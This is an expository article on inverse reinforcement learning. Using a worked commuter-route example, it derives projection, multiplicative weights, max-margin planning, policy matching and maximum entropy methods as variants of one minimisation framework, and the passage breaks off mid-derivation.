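# Unified loss functions for inverse reinforcement learning, from max-margin planning to maximum entropy

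## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number for each action an agent might take in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm starts with demonstrations, usually recordings of a person driving or flying a model helicopter, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. It needs a loss function, which measures how badly a candidate reward fits the recordings, and a way to reduce that loss. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers proposed several such losses, most of which are closely related, though they looked unrelated at the time.

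The usual reason for using IRL is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps off the kerb, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could state the weights. Copying the driver's actions directly is an alternative, but it fails in places the driver never went. A robot that has only learned to turn right at one intersection does not know what to do at the next, but if it has learned a preference for faster roads, it can apply that anywhere in the city. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, a Google Maps route-choice model with 360 million parameters, fitted to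 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Decision processes, visitation counts and features

Most IRL methods model the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a for each state, a probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state, a distribution over start states, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The MDPs here are episodic, meaning that the process stops when it reaches a terminal state, such as a destination. Many papers instead let the process run forever and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The difference is mostly one of notation. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fold the discount into the transition probabilities, which is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each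 step.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following a policy from a start state to an end produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions. The value function V_π(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under π, and its average over start states is the policy's return. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state.

Suppose a commuter drives from home to the office. A motorway runs directly from home to the office, and a side street runs from home to a junction. From the junction, a bridge and a park road both lead to the office. This example has three states, four actions and three possible trajectories, and nothing in it is random.

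What might the commuter care about? Suppose only distance and traffic lights. Each action then has a feature vector φ(s,a) = (kilometres, lights): (6, 0) for the motorway, (1, 1) for the side street, (2, 2) for the bridge and (3, 0) for the park road. A reward linear in these features has the form

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a),

where the weights θ are the unknowns. Both weights will normally be negative, since rewards are to be maximised and distance and lights are costs. Adding the features along a trajectory gives its total, Φ(ξ), and the trajectory's total reward is θ·Φ(ξ).

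| Route | Kilometres | Lights | Return, θ = (−1, −1) | Return, θ = (−1, −0.6) | Return, θ = (−1, −1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Side street and bridge | 3 | 3 | −6 | −4.8 | −8.7 |
| Side street and park road | 4 | 1 | −5 | −4.6 | −5.9 |

Real applications have the same structure on a larger scale. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states, and described each taxi driver's path with 22 numbers covering road type, speed, lanes and turns.

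A policy that mixes routes needs one more definition. The visitation count μ_π(s,a) is the expected number of times per episode that an agent following π takes action a in state s. If the commuter tosses a coin at home between the motorway and the side street, and always takes the park road from the junction, the counts are ½ for each of those three actions and 0 for the bridge. Not every set of numbers is a possible set of counts. What flows into a state has to flow out again, so for every non-terminal state s′

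Σ_a μ(s′,a) = P(start in s′) + Σ_{s,a} μ(s,a) P(s′|s,a).

The feature expectations of a policy are the expected feature totals along its trajectories. They follow directly from the visitation counts as Φ_π = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) φ(s,a). For the coin-tossing commuter, Φ_π = ½(6, 0) + ½(1, 1) + ½(3, 0) = (5, 0.5).

The return of a policy is then just the weights times the feature expectations. The argument takes one line, because θ is a constant and expectation is linear:

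return of π = E[Σ_t r(s_t,a_t)] = E[Σ_t θ·φ(s_t,a_t)] = θ·E[Σ_t φ(s_t,a_t)] = θ·Φ_π.

With θ = (−1, −1), the coin-tosser's return is −5.5, halfway between −6 for the motorway and −5 for the park road.

A great deal of the field rests on this identity. Once the features are fixed, everything about a policy that matters to its return, under any linear reward at all, sits in the short vector Φ_π. Abbeel and Ng used it to get round the problem of finding the right reward. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, Φ_E, then the two returns differ by at most

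|θ·Φ_π − θ·Φ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖Φ_π − Φ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every θ of length at most 1, the demonstrator's true weights included. The learner can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator without ever finding out what the demonstrator wanted. This goal is known as apprenticeship learning. It is easier than recovering the reward, for a reason the commuter can illustrate.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose the commuter takes the park road every morning. Write the weights as θ = (−a, −b), so that each kilometre lowers the reward by a and each traffic light lowers it by b. The park road beats the motorway when b < 2a and beats the bridge when b > a/2. Any reward that penalises a traffic light more than half a kilometre but less than two kilometres therefore explains the recordings perfectly. Recording the same trip for another year would not narrow this range. No amount of data can determine the scale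 of the weights either, because doubling every weight does not change the best route.

Worse, some rewards fit while explaining nothing. Optimality of the demonstrator amounts to the requirement

θ·Φ_E ≥ θ·Φ_π for every policy π,

and θ = 0 satisfies it, with zero on both sides. Under the zero reward every policy is optimal, the demonstrated one along with all the others. Ruling out zero by decree does not help much. A reward of 10 for arriving at the office, and nothing else, is not zero, and it too makes all three routes optimal.

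Ng and Russell had made this difficulty central to the subject in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. Rawat and Rust note that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same difficulty and call it the identification problem.

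If all the candidate rewards produce the same behaviour, the choice among them doesn't matter in the original environment, but a reward is usually learned for use somewhere else. If the park road closes, the commuter takes the bridge under the second set of weights in the table (−4.8 against −6) and the motorway under the third (−6 against −8.7), even though both sets explain the recordings without error. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this situation in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*. They call the rewards that explain the behaviour a "feasible set". Because rewards in this set can lead to different behaviour in a new setting, the learner needs a further criterion for choosing a policy.

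Matching feature expectations avoids the need to identify the true reward, but it leaves the choice of policy ambiguous. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many policies can have the same feature counts. If the town builds a second park road with the same length and the same lights, the features don't determine how the commuter should divide trips between the two.

Ill-posedness also makes success harder to measure. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones is a poor test when very different weights can be equally right. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) recommend instead measuring how much less value the policy derived from the learned reward achieves than the demonstrator's policy, with both evaluated under the true reward. This loss is zero whenever both policies are optimal. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward, so the measure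 only works on test problems.

### Planning as a search for the highest score

A second body of work feeds into these methods, and it did not begin with agents. Structured prediction is the task of predicting an output with many interlocking parts, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence, where ordinary classification predicts a single label. The standard approach gives every candidate output y for an input x a score, typically θ·f(x,y) for some vector f of features, and predicts the candidate that scores highest:

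ŷ = argmax_y θ·f(x,y).

There are usually too many candidates to list, so the predictor uses a search method that takes advantage of the fact that each candidate's score is a sum over its parts. Training means finding weights θ for which the correct output scores highest on each training input.

Planning in a deterministic environment is a problem of exactly this kind. With no chance events, a start state and a deterministic policy together fix a single trajectory, so choosing a policy comes down to choosing a path. The path's total reward is θ·Φ(ξ), and the planner wants

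ξ̂ = argmax_ξ θ·Φ(ξ)

over all the legal paths. The map plays the part of x, the path that of y, and Φ that of f. Since rewards add up along a path, the planner need not enumerate routes. It can work backwards from the destination with Bellman's equation, V⋆(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + V⋆(s′)], where s′ is the state that a leads to. With θ = (−1, −1) the junction is worth max(−4, −3) = −3, and home is worth max(−6, −2 − 3) = −5, by way of the park road. Fitting θ to demonstrated paths is then the training problem of structured prediction under another name.

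*Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) translates in the other direction, turning sentence parsing into an MDP. A state is a partly built parse tree, and an action expands one unfinished phrase using a grammar rule. For example, in "It was love at first sight", the parser can expand the verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase, or into a shorter verb phrase and a prepositional phrase. The reward for an action is the score of the rule it applies, and dead ends have a reward of minus infinity. An optimal policy builds the highest-scoring tree, and the optimal value at the start is that tree's log-probability under the grammar.

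The analogy fits less well in random environments, where an agent cannot simply pick the trajectory with the best score. On an icy road, for example, it can choose its actions but not whether it skids. Ratliff and colleagues therefore made the whole policy the output and represented it by its visitation counts. The score, θ·Φ_π, is still linear in θ, and the search runs over all counts that satisfy the flow equations. Randomness is harder to handle in methods that assign probabilities to individual trajectories.

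### Two traditions and the wish for a common loss

The algorithms of 2004 to 2010 grew out of these two lines of work. Abbeel and Ng came from reinforcement learning and aimed to match feature expectations, though they noticed that one step of their algorithm was the same optimisation a support vector machine uses to separate two sets of points by the widest gap. Ratliff and colleagues started from large-margin training for structured outputs, which they adapted to path planning for outdoor robots. They listed IRL and structured margin methods as separate strands of related work. They used the reward only to reproduce behaviour, whether or not the demonstrator really has one. In 2007 Neu and Szepesvári introduced policy matching, which compares action probabilities state by state. In 2008 Syed and Schapire recast apprenticeship learning with multiplicative updates, and Ziebart and colleagues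 proposed a maximum entropy model over whole paths, which they described as an extension of conditional random fields, a standard tool for labelling sequences. A version of the maximum entropy method for random environments followed in 2010.

Each of these papers had its own notation and justification, which made it hard to tell a new idea from a new derivation of an old one. Neu and Szepesvári argued that the algorithms differ mainly in what they count as "close enough" to the demonstrator, and wrote five of them as minimisations of a dissimilarity J(θ;D) between the weights θ and the demonstrations D. They also had a practical motive, because once parsing is written as an MDP, any IRL algorithm in that form can be used to train a parser. The common form also makes experiments cleaner, because if two methods share features, a planner and an optimiser, and differ only in J, then any difference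 in results has to come from J.

Teaching materials have mostly treated the families separately. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook forthcoming from Cambridge University Press, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) cover apprenticeship learning, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL under separate headings. They present maximum margin planning as a generalisation of apprenticeship learning, but introduce maximum entropy IRL with a new principle and a new optimisation problem. They describe it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although their equations use a single weight vector and a distribution over trajectories. Their general scheme for IRL alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, and leaves the objective for the reward update to each algorithm. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, also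 separates the two methods in its appendix. It formulates the margin method as a set of constraints that the demonstrator's policy must satisfy, and the entropy method as a likelihood to maximise.

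## Five algorithms written as one minimisation problem

In the framework of Neu and Szepesvári, the dissimilarity J(θ;D) is large when the best behaviour under the weights θ looks unlike the demonstrations D. All five algorithms try to reduce it in small steps of the form

θ_new = g(g⁻¹(θ) + αΔ).

Here Δ is the update direction, a vector with one entry per feature, and α is the step size. The link function g acts on each weight separately and determines whether the update is additive or multiplicative.

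With g(x) = x, the formula becomes the additive rule θ_new = θ + αΔ. With g(x) = exp(x), g⁻¹ is the logarithm, and the formula becomes the multiplicative rule θ_new = θ·exp(αΔ), applied to each weight separately. If αΔ is 0.1 for some feature, the additive rule moves a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 and a weight of 5 to 5.1, while the multiplicative rule moves them to about 0.55 and 5.53. Under the multiplicative rule, a weight can never change sign, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

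Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, compared the two kinds of update for ordinary linear prediction. Multiplicative updates tend to do well when there are many features and only a few of them count. Amid and Warmuth, in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, give an extreme case with 128 features, one of which is identical to the label. After half the examples, additive gradient descent still has an average loss of ½. (They reserve the name "link function" for the inverse of g, which can confuse anyone reading the two literatures together.)

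Ratliff and colleagues took their demonstrations from many maps and solved a series of planning problems, whereas IRL has a single environment. This difference was one obstacle to a common form. Neu and Szepesvári addressed this by combining all the maps into one large MDP, with no road from one map to another, and letting the start state determine which map the agent is on.

In the table below, Φ_θ stands for the feature expectations of an optimal policy under θ, with ties broken evenly.

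| Method | Dissimilarity J(θ;D) | Update Δ | Link g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | ‖Φ_θ − Φ_E‖ | β(Φ_E − Φ_θ) − βθ | x |
| Multiplicative weights (MWAL) | θ·Φ_θ − θ·Φ_E, with θ ≥ 0 | Φ_E − Φ_θ | exp(x) |
| Max-margin planning | max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_π] − θ·Φ_E + (λ/2)‖θ‖² | Φ_E − Φ_θ,c − λθ | x |
| Policy matching | ½ Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_θ − π_E]² | Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_E − π_θ] ∇π_θ | x |
| Maximum entropy | log Σ_ξ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) − θ·Φ_E | Φ_E − Σ_ξ P_θ(ξ)Φ(ξ) | x |

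In the max-margin row, cℓ_π is a bonus for departing from the demonstrations, Φ_θ,c belongs to the policy that scores highest with the bonus included, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. In the policy-matching row, π_θ and π_E are the probabilities of action a in state s, and μ_E(s) is the share of time the demonstrator spends in s. In the maximum-entropy row, P_θ(ξ) is proportional to exp(θ·Φ(ξ)), so the temperature is 1.

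Every update except policy matching's contains the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of some model behaviour, and the methods differ in which model behaviour they use. If the demonstrator passes fewer traffic lights than the model does, the weight on traffic lights goes down.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is designed to match the demonstrator's feature expectations. It sets a point Ψ to the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy, then updates Ψ by repeating the following steps.

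1. Set the weights to θ = Φ_E − Ψ.
2. Solve the MDP for the best policy under θ, and compute its feature expectations Φ_θ.
3. Move Ψ along the straight line towards Φ_θ, as far as the point nearest to Φ_E. That is, Ψ_new = Ψ + β(Φ_θ − Ψ), where β = (Φ_θ − Ψ)·(Φ_E − Ψ) / ‖Φ_θ − Ψ‖².
4. Stop when ‖Φ_E − Ψ‖ ≤ ε.

The point Ψ always belongs to a real policy, a mixed one that picks one of the policies found so far at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The number β is the probability that it picks the newest policy.

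In the commuter example, the routes have features (6, 0) for the motorway, (3, 3) for the bridge and (4, 1) for the park road, in kilometres and traffic lights, and the demonstrator always takes the park road. The algorithm starts from the motorway, so Ψ = (6, 0). The first weights are (4, 1) − (6, 0) = (−2, 1), which reward the commuter for stopping at traffic lights, and the bridge scores highest, at −3. The nearest point to (4, 1) on the line from the motorway to the bridge is halfway along, so β = ½ and Ψ = (4.5, 1.5). The second weights are (−0.5, −0.5), under which the park road scores highest. This time β = 1 and Ψ = (4, 1), so the algorithm stops.

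Why does each step help? The weights point from Ψ towards Φ_E, and the best policy under those weights goes at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator did. The line from Ψ to Φ_θ therefore sets off at less than a right angle to the target, and some point on it must be closer than Ψ. Abbeel and Ng turned this into a bound. With k features between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the algorithm stops after a number of iterations of order

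k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

They also had a max-margin version, which keeps all the earlier policies and finds the weights of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats each of them by the widest margin. On a 128 by 128 grid, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) argue that the max-margin version has the better theoretical rate and add that Abbeel and Ng had observed this in practice, but the original experiment, if anything, slightly favours projection.

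In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including careful driving and hitting as many cars as possible. They ran 30 iterations and chose a policy by inspection. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the aggressive one. They were pleased that the weights mostly made sense, but their theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights, and the commuter's first reward is a reason to be cautious about interpreting them.

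A more basic reason not to read too much into these weights is that they shrink towards zero as the algorithm improves. Since θ = Φ_E − Ψ, the length of the weight vector is the remaining distance between Ψ and Φ_E. When the commuter's Ψ reached (4, 1), the weights became (0, 0), and a zero reward explains nothing. The algorithm's output is the mixed policy, which Neu and Szepesvári could not use because they wanted a parser that always returns the same tree for a given sentence. They dropped the mixing step and kept the weight vector that did best on held-out data. This is reasonable, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for the mixed policy does not carry over to it.

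The distance ‖Φ_θ − Φ_E‖ also depends on the units. In kilometres, the motorway and the bridge are equally far from the park road, at √5 ≈ 2.2. In hundreds of metres, the motorway is 20.0 away and the bridge only 10.2. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), a repost of their 2007 policy-matching paper, Neu and Szepesvári stress that Abbeel and Ng's method needs the right feature scales in advance. They later gave the same warning about MWAL and max-margin planning, but exempted policy matching and maximum entropy, which compare probabilities.

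### Multiplicative weights

Matching a demonstrator also means matching the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly.

Suppose the commuter has never noticed the park road and alternates between the motorway and the bridge. The average feature vector is Φ_E = (4.5, 1.5). The projection algorithm, started from the motorway, reaches this point in one step and returns the same half-and-half mixture. The park road, at (4, 1), is shorter and has fewer lights, so anyone who dislikes distance and lights should prefer it.

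Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), exploits this kind of knowledge. It assumes that the user knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never worse. For the commuter, the features become minus the kilometres and minus the lights. The weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire also require them to add up to 1. They treat the problem as a two-player game in which one player chooses a mixed policy ψ and the other chooses the weights that make this policy look worst next to the demonstrator:

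v* = max_ψ min_θ [θ·Φ_ψ − θ·Φ_E].

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the weights are chosen before the policy, and for any fixed weights an optimal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. For the absent-minded commuter, v* is 0.5, because the park road beats the demonstrator's average by half a kilometre and half a light, and any weighted average of two halves is a half.

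The number of possible policies is far too large to solve the game directly. MWAL instead begins with equal weights, finds the best policy under them, and compares its features with the demonstrator's. It then shrinks the weight of each feature in proportion to how well the policy already does on it, so that the next policy has to attend to the others. In full, each unnormalised weight W_i changes by

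W_i ← W_i · b^G_i, where G_i = [(1 − γ)(Φ_θ,i − Φ_E,i) + 2] / 4 and b = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)),

and the algorithm then divides by the sum of the weights. The formula for G_i just squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. After T rounds, MWAL returns a mixed policy that gives each of the T policies equal probability.

The required number of rounds grows with ln k, while the bound for projection grows with k ln k. With a thousand features, this means far fewer rounds in theory. Neu and Szepesvári tried the prescribed step size in preliminary parsing experiments, found that it did badly, and left it out of their comparison. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) identifies the need to solve a whole MDP at every iteration as the main practical limitation of both algorithms.

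MWAL can run without a demonstrator if Φ_E is set to zero. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case. For the commuter that is the bridge, whose larger cost is 3, against 4 for the park road and 6 for the motorway. This result depends on an arbitrary choice of units, which treats one kilometre as equivalent to one traffic light.

When the signs of the reward weights are unknown, Syed and Schapire give every feature a twin with the opposite sign and add one feature that is always zero. The algorithm then runs as before, but it loses its advantage over the demonstrator. If a policy gains on some feature, it loses equally on the twin, and the opposing player can put all the weight on the twin. The best reply is to match the demonstrator on every feature or, failing that, to minimise the largest gap on any single feature. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues list MWAL as a method for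 minimising this largest gap. This fits the version with doubled features, but not the version with known signs, which sends the absent-minded commuter through the park.

### Deriving one method from another

Neu and Szepesvári claim that the MWAL and projection updates can both be derived from the max-margin planning update. The derivations are short and go through a simpler algorithm, the perceptron.

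Begin with the max-margin dissimilarity in the table and set both c and λ to zero. The bonus and the penalty disappear, which leaves

J(θ;D) = max_π θ·Φ_π − θ·Φ_E = θ·Φ_θ − θ·Φ_E.

This is the perceptron loss, the amount by which the best policy outscores the demonstrator. To differentiate it, note that the maximum runs over a finite number of deterministic policies, each of which contributes a linear function of θ with slope Φ_π. Unless two policies are tied, a small change in θ leaves the winner in place, so the slope of the maximum is the winner's slope, Φ_θ. The gradient of J is therefore Φ_θ − Φ_E, and a downhill step gives

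θ_new = θ + α(Φ_E − Φ_θ).

When there is a tie, the algorithm can use the slope of any tied option, which makes it a subgradient method. The algorithm is named after the perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example.

For the commuter who always takes the park road, let α = 1 and the starting weights be (−1, −0.1). The bridge scores highest, so the update adds (4, 1) − (3, 3) = (1, −2) and the weights become (0, −2.1). Distance now has zero weight, so the motorway scores highest. The next update adds (4, 1) − (6, 0) = (−2, 1), giving (−2, −1.1). Under these weights, the park road scores −9.1, the bridge −9.3 and the motorway −12. The park road now scores highest, so the update is zero and learning stops. It leads the bridge by only 0.2, but the perceptron loss is zero however small the lead is.

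To get MWAL, keep the same Δ and switch the link function to the exponential:

θ_i ← θ_i · exp(α(Φ_E,i − Φ_θ,i)).

Syed and Schapire's rule is equivalent to the formula above, with α = (1 − γ) ln(1/b) / 4. The "+ 2" in G_i multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by the sum removes it. The user still has to know the signs of the weights, because an exponential cannot produce a negative weight.

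For projection, set c = 0 and λ = 1. The max-margin update is then Φ_E − Φ_θ − θ. Now go back to the projection algorithm, where θ = Φ_E − Ψ at every round, and substitute the rule for moving Ψ:

θ_new = Φ_E − Ψ_new
= θ − β(Φ_θ − Ψ)
= θ + β(Φ_E − Φ_θ) − β(Φ_E − Ψ)
= θ + β(Φ_E − Φ_θ − θ).

This is a max-margin step of size β. In the first round of the commuter's example, it takes (−2, 1) to (−2, 1) + ½[(1, −2) − (−2, 1)] = (−0.5, −0.5), as before. So the earliest of the five algorithms uses a max-margin update with an unusual rule for the step size, although the max-margin method came two years later.

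### What the updates minimise

All of this algebra is correct, but the projection update does not minimise the dissimilarity printed beside it.

For the commuter on the park road, with weights (−1, −b), the dissimilarity ‖Φ_θ − Φ_E‖ depends on which route is optimal. If b is below ½, the bridge is optimal and the dissimilarity is √5. Between ½ and 2, the park road is optimal and it is zero. Above 2, the motorway is optimal and it is √5 again. The function is piecewise constant, with jumps at ½ and 2. Its gradient is zero everywhere it exists, so a method that followed this gradient would never move. Neu and Szepesvári are aware of the problem and remark, in their paragraph on regularisation, that all the methods are steepest descent methods except projection, an exception that deserves more discussion than they give it.

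The projection algorithm descends the function just derived, the perceptron loss with a penalty of ½‖θ‖². It also minimises a function defined in terms of policies. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) consider the set K of all feature expectations that mixed policies can achieve. For the commuter, K is the triangle with the three routes at its corners. On this set they define h(x) = ½‖x − Φ_E‖², whose downhill direction at Ψ is Φ_E − Ψ. A method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 minimises such a function by finding the corner of K furthest in the downhill direction and moving part of the way towards it. Finding that corner means solving an MDP with weights Φ_E − Ψ, so the Frank-Wolfe method applied to h is the projection algorithm. Optimisation textbooks nevertheless classify Frank-Wolfe as a "projection-free" method, a mismatch in names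 that Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues also point out.

The two answers agree because they are two views of one problem. Adding the penalty to the perceptron loss and exchanging minimum and maximum gives

min_θ max_{x in K} [θ·(x − Φ_E) + ½‖θ‖²] = max_{x in K} −½‖x − Φ_E‖²,

since for fixed x the best choice is θ = Φ_E − x. Bach (2012), in *Duality between subgradient and conditional gradient methods*, proved that this holds step by step as well. For a loss of this kind with a squared penalty, a subgradient method on the weights and a Frank-Wolfe method on the other side produce the same sequence. This also explains the special step sizes. The formula for β looks arbitrary as a rule for changing rewards, but on the policy side it is simply the point on the line nearest to the target.

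This identification let Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues borrow a known improvement, "away steps", which remove probability from policies that were added in early rounds and are no longer needed. With away steps, the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for the standard method. In their tests, the modified method converged faster on both a small grid and a driving simulator.

The same identification shows that projection is a poor way to learn a reward. If some policy achieves Φ_E, the perceptron loss cannot go below zero, and it equals zero at θ = 0, where the penalty is also smallest. The zero reward is therefore the unique minimum of the function that projection descends, which is why the commuter's weights vanished. The minimum is nonzero only if Φ_E lies outside K, which can happen with finite data. For example, a bus that is late half the time might be punctual throughout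 the recorded week. No policy achieves those averages, so the weights converge to the difference between the sample averages and the nearest achievable point. Without the penalty, the perceptron loss would have no minimum in this case, because some weights make it negative and doubling those weights doubles the loss.

MWAL has the same loss, but Syed and Schapire avoid the difficulty by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which rules out zero. Neu and Szepesvári's version requires only that the weights be non-negative. In the absent-minded commuter example, the park road beats the demonstrator by 0.5 on each feature, so every update multiplies both weights by exp(−0.5α). Normalisation returns them to (½, ½) and keeps the loss at 0.5, the value of the game, whereas without it the weights and the loss shrink towards zero. For a given sequence of step sizes, the algorithm tries the same routes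 either way, because the best route depends only on the ratio of the weights. But the guarantee that v* measures an improvement over the demonstrator is meaningful only when the weights are normalised, and Neu and Szepesvári repeat it in their framework without that constraint.

Neu and Szepesvári find it "somewhat disputable" whether maximum entropy counts as IRL, because its dissimilarity does not use an optimal policy. It compares the demonstrations with a distribution over trajectories in which poor routes keep some probability. The objection is fair by their own definition, which requires a reward whose optimal behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. However, a strict reading of that definition would also exclude max-margin planning, since its winning policy is optimal for an altered reward that includes the bonus. If IRL means inferring a reward from behaviour, both methods qualify.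 Maximum entropy also avoids the zero-reward problem here, because zero weights give each of the commuter's three routes a probability of one third, which is a bad fit to someone who always takes the same one.

### A template or a single loss

In one sense, these algorithms are unified because they share a template with blanks for J, Δ, α and g. This is a weak claim, since any procedure that turns one weight vector into another fits the update formula with g(x) = x, α = 1 and Δ equal to the new weights minus the old. The formula restricts which algorithms fit only when something ties Δ to J, such as the requirement that Δ be a downhill direction. Projection fails that requirement.

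Templates can still be useful, because they make experiments cleaner and sometimes support a general theorem. For example, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) take the problem of minimising any convex function f of a policy's visitation counts and rewrite it as a game between a player who chooses policies and a player who chooses costs. Their template leaves open the choice of f and of each player's learning rule. If both rules keep their average regret (the shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) to order 1/√K after K rounds, the averaged policy comes within order 1/√K of the optimum. Their table of special cases includes projection and MWAL, but also pure exploration, where the agent spreads its visits as evenly as it can and there is no demonstrator, so two methods can fit the template without being much alike.

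The same paper shows that, for some choices of f, no fixed reward has exactly the desired policies as its optimal ones. Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy for f may have to randomise. For example, suppose a commuter tosses a coin each day to choose between the motorway and the park road. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take the motorway every day. A feature-matching method that returns only a reward will therefore lose information that the mixed policy contained.

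The stronger kind of unification writes down one loss with a few adjustable parameters and recovers each method by setting them. This claim can fail, since the algebra either works or does not. Projection and MWAL have such a loss between them. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues write both as

max_ψ min_{θ in W} [θ·Φ_ψ − θ·Φ_E],

where the parameter is the set W of allowed weights. If W contains all vectors of length at most 1, the worst weights point from Φ_ψ straight towards Φ_E, and the inner minimum is −‖Φ_ψ − Φ_E‖, which gives Abbeel and Ng's problem. If W contains the non-negative weights that add up to 1, the result is Syed and Schapire's. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) treats the two sets as alternative choices in the same way.

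*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) makes this stronger kind of claim for four other methods (SQIL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL and ML-IRL), treating them all as ways to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's behaviour. But SQIL and IQ-Learn optimise regularised versions of the likelihood, and the equivalence for f-IRL covers a basic form in which the reward depends only on the state.

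The five methods in Neu and Szepesvári's framework share only a template. Within it, max-margin planning, the perceptron, MWAL and projection form a parametric family, with settings for the margin scale c, the penalty λ, the link function and the step size. Policy matching and maximum entropy are outside this family because no setting of these four parameters turns a comparison with the single best policy into a comparison of probabilities. Within the family, only a positive c can remove zero weights as a minimum, since the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and neither the link function nor the step size removes that minimum.

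## Max-margin planning and its soft-margin variants

A positive margin scale c rules out zero weights because it makes a tie count as a failure. In max-margin planning, the demonstrated plan has to beat every other plan by a margin that grows with the difference between them. A route that leaves the demonstrated one for a single block may score almost as well, while a route through the next town has to score much worse. The margin also makes a small error in the map or the features less likely to change which route scores best.

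### From one constraint per policy to one planning problem

Let ℓ(s,a) be a non-negative number for how bad it is to take action a in state s when the demonstrator did something else. The loss of a policy is the expected total, ℓ_π = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) ℓ(s,a). The simplest choice is the Hamming loss, which is 0 for actions on the demonstrated path and 1 for all others. The requirement is then

θ·Φ_E ≥ θ·Φ_π + cℓ_π for every policy π.

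The margin constraints alone do not determine a reward. If the demonstration scores even slightly higher than every competitor under some θ, multiplying θ by a large enough number satisfies the constraints. Max-margin planning therefore minimises ½‖θ‖² to find the shortest weight vector that satisfies them.

The commuter always drives by the park road, which has features (4, 1) in kilometres and lights. The motorway (6, 0) and the bridge (3, 3) each involve one action that the commuter never takes, so both have a loss of 1. With θ = (−a, −b) and c = 1, the constraints are 2a − b ≥ 1 and 2b − a ≥ 1. The shortest solution is a = b = 1, a single answer where previously any b between a/2 and 2a explained the recordings.

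The extra information came from ℓ, though, not from the commuter, so the margin makes the answer unique but no more likely to be the commuter's real preference. If ℓ instead counts kilometres driven off the demonstrated route, the required leads are 6 and 2, and the solution is a ≈ 4.67 and b ≈ 3.33. A traffic light is then as bad as 0.71 kilometres of driving, instead of one kilometre.

In a town with 30 successive forks there are over a billion routes, each with its own constraint. But if the demonstration beats its strongest competitor, it beats them all, so one constraint is enough:

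θ·Φ_E ≥ max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_π].

Both terms inside the maximum are sums over actions, so the right-hand side is an ordinary planning problem that any planner can solve, with reward θ·φ(s,a) + cℓ(s,a) for taking action a in state s. This is called loss-augmented planning. The loss term adds a bonus for leaving the demonstrated path, and the demonstration has to beat alternatives whose scores include that bonus.

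A general-purpose solver still cannot accept a constraint with a maximum inside it. Ratliff and colleagues get rid of the maximum with linear programming duality. Suppose that a function v, equal to zero at terminal states, satisfies

v(s) ≥ θ·φ(s,a) + cℓ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

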